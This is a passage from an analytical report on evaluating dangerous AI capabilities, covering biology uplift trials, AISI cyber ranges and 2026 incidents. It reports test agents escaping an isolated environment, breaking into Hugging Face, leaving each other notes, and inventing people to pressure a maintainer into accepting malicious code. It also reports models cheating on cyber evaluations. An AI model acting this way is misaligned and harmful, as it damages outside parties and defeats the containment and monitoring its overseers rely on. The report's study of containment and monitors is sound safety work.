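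The objection is much stronger for misuse than for a model acting alone. A criminal can hire help, buy tools or use a second AI model for whatever the first does badly. A model acting alone has fewer ways to fill a gap, though it might also pay or trick someone into helping. A failed step is therefore reassuring about misuse only if the attacker couldn't get it done any other way, which depends on who the attacker is. A missing laboratory skill might stop an isolated amateur but not a group that includes a trained biologist.

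Help with individual steps doesn't guarantee success either. In one laboratory trial, novices who used AI got further on some steps but were not significantly more likely to finish. So the objection shows only that one weakness is not enough to call a model safe, not that the model is dangerous. Evaluators can partly test whether help with the weak step would be enough by having a person give the agent hints, which Goemans and colleagues allow for. If the model still fails after someone has done its weakest step for it, the case that it is incapable is considerably stronger.

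## Trials with people and harmless laboratory work

Some evaluators test people, because tests of a model alone can't show whether a person could complete a step the model fails or use the information it provides. They give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The difference in success between the two groups is a direct estimate of uplift.

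### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, and both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

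The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three were the core tasks and together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help. The organisers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them.

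The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance. It lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the trial ended, but before anyone had seen which results belonged to which group.

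| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. Its best result was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, a lead that large would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time if AI made no difference. However, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, which makes a chance result like this more likely, and a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons would require a probability of about 1.25% or less.

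### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so a few individuals could have changed the main result. With two more finishers, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

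Active Site had expected far more people to finish. It sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that effect would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

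Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. For a hypothetical further task of the same kind, they estimated that the success rate with AI would be 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. Still, the upper limit makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect on a typical task.

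The AI group also made more progress within tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the fifth, so a small early lead reappears at every later step. Treating them as independent therefore overstates the evidence: a lead on at least 21 steps would then happen only about once in 180,000 trials if AI made no difference. An analysis that treats each task as a sequence gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. These results are decent evidence that AI gave some help, but they are a poor guide to how much.

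### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier, much smaller trial than *Active Site's*, held at the Los Alamos laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day task with a harmless bacterium. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 26% of the time.

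Almost everyone got through the first day, but on the second, three of five participants succeeded with AI and one of four without it. Experts helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates don't measure what a novice could do alone.

In early sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed not to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

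The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task had been too easy, and that a good one should be nearly impossible without AI. Active Site's core tasks came close to that, but were nearly impossible with AI too. When almost no one succeeds without AI, a large effect is obvious but a modest one is hard to detect. The Los Alamos researchers also suggest letting people attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. This would have helped Active Site, whose participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus.

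More controversially, they think such trials should aim for detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. That is a reasonable way to find out how AI helps, but it is less useful to a developer who has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Untrained hands or bad advice

Laboratory work, like the design of nuclear weapons, depends on tacit skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

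The results of the individual tasks don't fit very well with the obvious explanation for the trial's overall result, which is that AI supplied knowledge when the novices lacked skill. Active Site had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends so much on tacit skill, but more than half the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA involves a lot of planning that people can do at a computer, where a language model ought to be strong. Yet completing that task was the only one of the 22 steps at which the internet group did better than the AI group.

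Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a better explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used an unsuitable method.

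That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. This is about twice the 21% success rate from the original count. The higher figure probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with the right pieces, because people who chose them correctly may also have been better at lab work. However, bad advice from the models caused some of the mistakes that looked like clumsiness.

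This makes the trial's result less reassuring about later models. People acquire manual skill slowly and one at a time, but a developer can correct bad advice for every user at once by releasing a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back and handle badly written questions better.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

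Most uplift studies involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked at computers on eight sets of biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, which was higher than the experts' score.

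The models came from much the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better models can't explain why the effect was so much larger. The nature of the work probably explains a good part of the difference. AI gave an advantage on every set of problems except a long virology exercise, for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. Much of AI's contribution seems to have been finding the right information, which everyone in that exercise already had.

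Other studies of written work have given mixed results. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, AI helped novices write workable laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic later reported that participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, but that trial had only eight to ten people in each group.

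Gupta and colleagues set out to make such studies comparable. Their trial, run for Amazon, had 527 usable participants or teams in three groups. The first group wrote an attack plan without AI on one day and revised it with AI on another, the second wrote a plan without AI, and the third used AI from the start. Comparing the groups shows separately how much AI helps people create a plan and how much it helps them improve one. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both kinds of help.

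They also list ten earlier studies. Only two, Anthropic's with Opus 4 and the one by Zhang and colleagues, reported a large gain, and neither involved laboratory work.

| Trial | People | Type of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference on the main measure |
| Los Alamos | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded first time, against 1 of 5 |
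| Anthropic (2025) | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | Written | Mild gain at most, not significant |
| Anthropic (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Written | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices or teams | Written | Material gain for radiological weapons only |

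A plan can earn a good mark and still fail in practice. Gupta and colleagues asked their expert graders to rate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and not to penalise brief plans if the writer could probably have filled in the details given more time. Both instructions were fair to participants who had only a few hours, but missing details and errors carried over from earlier stages are two of the main reasons real laboratory work goes wrong.

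Novices are also poor judges of their own plans. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer. A confident mistake that would lose a mark in an exam can waste weeks of work in a laboratory, and the person may not know which step to change.

Experts have trouble judging plans too. Gupta and colleagues asked one panel of scientists and another of specialists in terrorism and security how likely the AI-assisted plans were to succeed. For biological weapons, the scientists put the chance that a plan would deliver the weapon at 7% on average, and the security specialists put it at 25%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two averages, which is the less cautious choice in a safety test. This choice determined whether the estimated chance of mass casualties exceeded the study's 4% threshold,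 which came from records of past plots. The scientists' estimate was 2.6%, and the security specialists' was 19.6%.

### Forecasts of the Active Site result

Developers might be able to ask experts instead of running such a trial, if the experts could predict its results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested how well people could predict one trial's results for the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

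| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. Active Site's own planning assumptions were also far too high.

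The trial refutes some of these forecasts more firmly than others. Four of 77 people finished, so the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, and the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The two overall medians also imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25. That was probably wrong too, but the trial doesn't rule it out, because its interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

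Expert judgement was therefore a poor substitute for this test. The error was on the cautious side, since people who expect too much uplift will take too many precautions. But this was only one trial, and developers can't count on experts always erring in that direction. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so people who overestimate novices may still underestimate the models.

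Experts still have to judge what a laboratory result means for real-world risk. Parry and colleagues had 77 experts estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

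That is a small change after such a surprise, but it makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an outbreak. The respondents' answers to hypothetical questions suggest that they saw it this way. If a future trial found that 50% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, instead of 5%, the median risk estimate would rise only about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%.

Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, which it may be, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved toward the group.

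### What the volunteers and the virus stand for

Critics of novice trials argue that people who already have some training are more worrying. A graduate student stuck on one difficult step can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer. Such people may benefit from a new model long before a complete beginner does, so a trial with beginners would detect the danger late. OpenAI's early results weakly support this, since its experts gained more than its students. Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence. PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic scenario earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet, a significant difference, although none of their plans was fully workable.

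The main reply is that there are far more novices. If a country had 1,000 untrained people for every trained virologist, and both were equally likely to want to cause an outbreak, a model that gave each novice a one-in-500 chance of success would add more danger than one that guaranteed every virologist success. The numbers are invented and the assumption of equal motives is doubtful, but the example shows why a small effect on novices still matters. Both groups need testing. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, acknowledges in an essay for METR that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. He says trials with expert teams will be harder because experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

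Another criticism is that the volunteers got too little out of the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment can be the easiest way to show what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI averaged 25%. A determined criminal might spend months learning to use a model well, or use software someone else has built around it.

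There is some evidence against this criticism. Participants in the Active Site trial who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. But the heaviest users may have been the people having the most difficulty, so this doesn't show that better use would have made no difference. Hong and colleagues accept that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. It is still a useful measure of what ordinary beginners did with the models after four hours of training.

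Nobody knows whether the real task is easier or harder than the trial with a harmless virus. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified the DNA work. Participants did the tasks separately, so they didn't have to carry their own products through from start to finish. A criminal would have to do all of that extra work, risk infection and keep the work secret. But a criminal could also take a year and consult anyone willing to answer, while participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and couldn't ask an acquaintance for help.

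Most respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues expected success on the core tasks to correlate closely with success at making a real virus over several months. The whole trial depends on this assumption, and the evidence for it is the opinion of a group that had just misjudged the trial.

### Slow trials and fast models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after it ended. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In a proposal that METR published, Righetti therefore suggested a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models. Developers would still use benchmarks for every release, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores.

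The proposal assumes that developers can correct a mistake. If a trial found that a model already in use gave dangerous help, its developer could tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk might be tolerable. Righetti points out that this doesn't work for openly released models, so their trials would have to come before release. He also wants developers to build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, since good safeguards can take months to develop.

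Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can also become too easy for models within months. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Righetti thinks people who can run a trial are scarcer than money. Setting up Active Site's took four people more than a year, though he expects later ones to go faster.

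Some trials of newer models have been much smaller. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used its own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

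Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't quite support that conclusion because it had no internet-only comparison group. The many scores of zero do suggest that both models left most beginners far from a usable plan. But evaluators should worry about the person who scored 56, because a single capable user would be enough to cause harm, and an average or median largely hides that person's result.

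Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site's trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat trial of the same size could not reliably detect changes that small. It would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points over the internet group, the effect size Righetti gives as an example of what future trials might find.

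## Simulated networks and the test that reached real ones

Evaluators can imitate a cyberattack much more closely than the making of a biological weapon. A practice network can run the same operating systems and programs as a real company's. An attacker uses the same tools on both networks and, in each case, either obtains the protected data or doesn't. Evaluators can also rebuild the network afterwards and let the model try again.

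A *cyber range* is a simulated network where people or AI models can practise attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an AI agent a goal on a range, such as finding protected data, and leaves it to work alone through many steps. The range is therefore an end-to-end test, unlike exercises that separately test the ability to find a flaw and the ability to exploit it.

### Results on AISI's ranges

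One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, so the range doesn't test whether a model could get in from outside.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got about a third of the way. GLM-5.2, an openly released model from June 2026, got about as far, stalling at around step 11. AISI points out that the stalling point doesn't show why the model stalled. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

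In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no earlier model had finished. So a result for "Mythos Preview" was out of date within weeks, although the model's name hadn't changed.

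By then AISI's shorter exercises could barely measure the leading models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could read and write. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had much stronger security than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find.

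AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

| Range | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
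| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The samples are so small that if GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still finish at least that far ahead about 18% of the time by chance. But the jump on Zero Energy is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on that network, which puts its true success rate there at 78% or more, at 95% confidence.

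That figure applies to one network, where an error in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Twelve runs against the same faulty network are weaker evidence about companies in general than one run against each of twelve different networks would be.

The results also depended on how long AISI let the models work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter exercises. With that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly have failed all twelve runs, and an evaluator might have concluded that the range was well beyond the model's ability.

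### What the ranges leave out

The early ranges had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected. In a real company, a 15-hour attack would give a security team a long time to spot the intruder and shut it out.

Getting past defenders is also the skill that improved least between two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the average score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while the average for evasion, or avoiding detection, rose from 51% to 52%. A range without defenders therefore mostly measures the skills that have improved.

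Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet it beat AISI's hardened range in every run it finished. These findings may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI switched off one important set of Windows protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and Zero Energy's software lacked the latest security updates.

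Other omissions make a range harder than a real network. Nobody works at Zero Energy's fictional company, so nobody reuses a password or opens a suspicious attachment. The company also has no forgotten old machines, and it keeps all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Because there are errors in both directions, it is hard to say whether a range score overstates or understates the danger to an ordinary company.

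Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may lack the skill its score implies, although cheating can itself take considerable skill.

### Whether anyone has validated the ranges

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models' success rates on simulated networks with their success rates against real ones, which would be the equivalent of checking a weapons code against past explosions. AISI said in May that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

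Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes closest to a check, comparing test scores with evidence from real software. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI examined the two abilities separately because an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, including AISI's ranges, into a single exploitation index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's own trials on real software, it was also much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

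The evidence on discovery came from companies that had used the model to look for flaws in their own products. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for this work, and an older model might also have found many more flaws if people had spent that much running it.

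The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already searched their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model had clearly improved at exploiting flaws but not clearly at finding them, though it did seem to raise fewer false alarms and to judge better which flaws were serious.

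This is only a partial validation, because the test scores mostly concerned exploitation and the evidence from companies mostly concerned discovery. Neither involved breaking into a working network with people defending it.

Evaluators could legally test models on real networks if the owners consented, as companies already do when they pay human testers to break into their systems. UK AISI took a step in this direction when it spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in a trial copy of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems as a result. If evaluators ran a series of authorised attacks on real networks and recorded the failures as carefully as the successes, they would learn how far to trust results from simulated networks.

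### The July 2026 incident

The escape of OpenAI's models provided a less controlled comparison. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published in August. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had switched off some of their safeguards to estimate their maximum capabilities. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection.

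The agents' task came from ExploitGym, a public set of exercises built on real software flaws and one of the tests in Epoch AI's index. On 8 July some of the agents escaped the isolated environment and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the solutions to the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its live systems, gained administrator-level control there and copied four private collections of code. They also attacked one other service.

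Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to use a leading American AI model in their defence, but the model's restrictions on cyber work hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

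There had been warnings for two months. In May, during ordinary training runs, agents that couldn't complete their tasks had begun looking for ways onto the internet and leaving one another notes on an internal system. Some succeeded, and a team at OpenAI noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, but they decided it didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity disabled the internal system. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out again a day later.

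The research model was in training while those earlier gaps were open, so it may have learned from them that such routes existed. Impossible tasks may have contributed too. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the exercises ask for. An agent assigned one of the other flaws could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI has acknowledged that an impossible task led to the first attempt in May, but it is unclear whether the July agents also had impossible tasks.

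OpenAI said the incident showed that abilities measured in simulation carry over to the real world. The evidence for this is good but narrow. Hugging Face was a working company with real defences, and nobody had prepared it as a target. But the attack involved many agents using a great deal of computing power, and they benefited from carelessness by real users, which simulated networks leave out. One success is also weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. OpenAI's investigators also recorded failed attempts, which makes this record more useful for validation than most accounts of real attacks.

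The incident also weakens the inference that a model that fails a hard range couldn't break into a real network. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in and later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The research model did most of the hacking in July, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken in alone. Still, a company's real network can evidently be an easier target than AISI's hardest range.

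The other lesson concerns elicitation, since the effort to bring out the models' full ability also turned a simulated attack into a real one. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. This suggests separating refusal from monitoring. An evaluator has to stop the model from refusing, but can still run a monitor that halts the test if the model acts outside it, without affecting a score earned within the test.

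### Incidents at outside evaluators

AISI had its own incident later the same month, while testing seven models on two ranges with safeguards off. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

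In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because a person was alert. It also couldn't tell how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

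AISI had left internet access open, so no model broke out of anything here. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes behaved this way when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders, and AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

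A third case involved Irregular, which tests models for several AI companies. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. OpenAI (2026) reports that a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The break-in took little skill. The model was only following instructions, and it did real damage because the evaluator had made two ordinary mistakes.

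AISI discovered the problem three days after the behaviour began and stopped its tests within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch a test while it ran. OpenAI took eleven days to detect the July escape.

### Testing less, or containing the tests better

One could conclude that evaluators should test less fully, because Hugging Face, the software maintainer and the owner of the website never agreed to take part in an experiment. An evaluator who can't guarantee containment could test single steps, leave some safeguards on, or assume that a very capable model is dangerous. Evaluators lose less information by making that assumption than they used to, because they would learn little from another full test once a model has beaten the hardest range in every run.

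AISI adopted a temporary version of this policy when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. None of the organisations involved seems to have proposed making the pause permanent. The objection is that criminals will look for dangerous abilities even if developers don't, so a developer that holds back may release a model without knowing what it can do for them. Testing less would also leave much of the risk in place. The first escapes at OpenAI happened in May during training on ordinary tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet. A company that never tested for hacking ability would therefore still need strong containment.

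The organisations have mostly chosen to contain full tests better. By 1 October AISI had resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including who approves internet access and when a test must stop. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to limit agents to access that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns them not to rely on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

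Better containment makes tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it, and an agent without it may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands. Evaluators can copy the tools and documents an attacker would want into the closed environment, but they have to guess in advance what those are. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what the company calls an offline world, which it has built for training and testing its most capable models.

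The harder problem is knowing whether the containment works. A closed computer environment is made of software, and the models are tested inside it because they may be good at finding flaws in software. A model could therefore look for a way out, unlike the plutonium in a subcritical experiment, which can't search for a way around the limits that prevent a chain reaction. To run the test safely, an evaluator needs an inability argument, a case that the model can't break out, and that argument concerns the same skill the test is supposed to measure.

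OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment before relying on it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates separate computers), reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better to find such gaps deliberately, but a later model may find others. Models' behaviour isn't obviously improving either. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

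For these reasons, OpenAI concluded that its controls must be independent, much as the Department of Energy requires two independent measures against an accidental nuclear detonation. For example, a monitor on separate machines can still stop a test after the model has broken through the barrier around it. Evaluators can check the monitor by staging a harmless escape and timing the shutdown.

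## How developers and governments decide on incomplete evidence

Even a well-run test often ends without a clear answer, and the developer must still decide what to do with the model. Officials who assess nuclear weapons also decide on partial evidence, but the law sets who must report each year and what they must state. AI developers mostly wrote their own rules, and since 2025 they have had to apply those rules to models they could no longer show to be harmless.

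### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stricter than those it had used for any earlier model. It had not found that the model was dangerous, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks related to CBRN weapons. Some outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic said that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. This makes sense because a model far below the threshold fails nearly every test, while one close to it gives mixed results. Evaluators therefore need the most time when a finished model is waiting for release.

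According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required stronger protections for a model unless the company had determined that it was "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. Under this rule, a developer whose test is inconclusive must apply the stronger protections, which reduces the incentive to test badly. Some incentive remains, because a weak test can also produce a low score that makes a model look far below the threshold.

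Under ASL-3, classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards and pays outsiders who find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. The doubt that prompted these measures concerned a threshold covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones.

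Anthropic did claim one negative result, that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy still contained no public definition. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. The critic has a point, because outsiders can't judge whether a model needs ASL-4 without a public definition of it.

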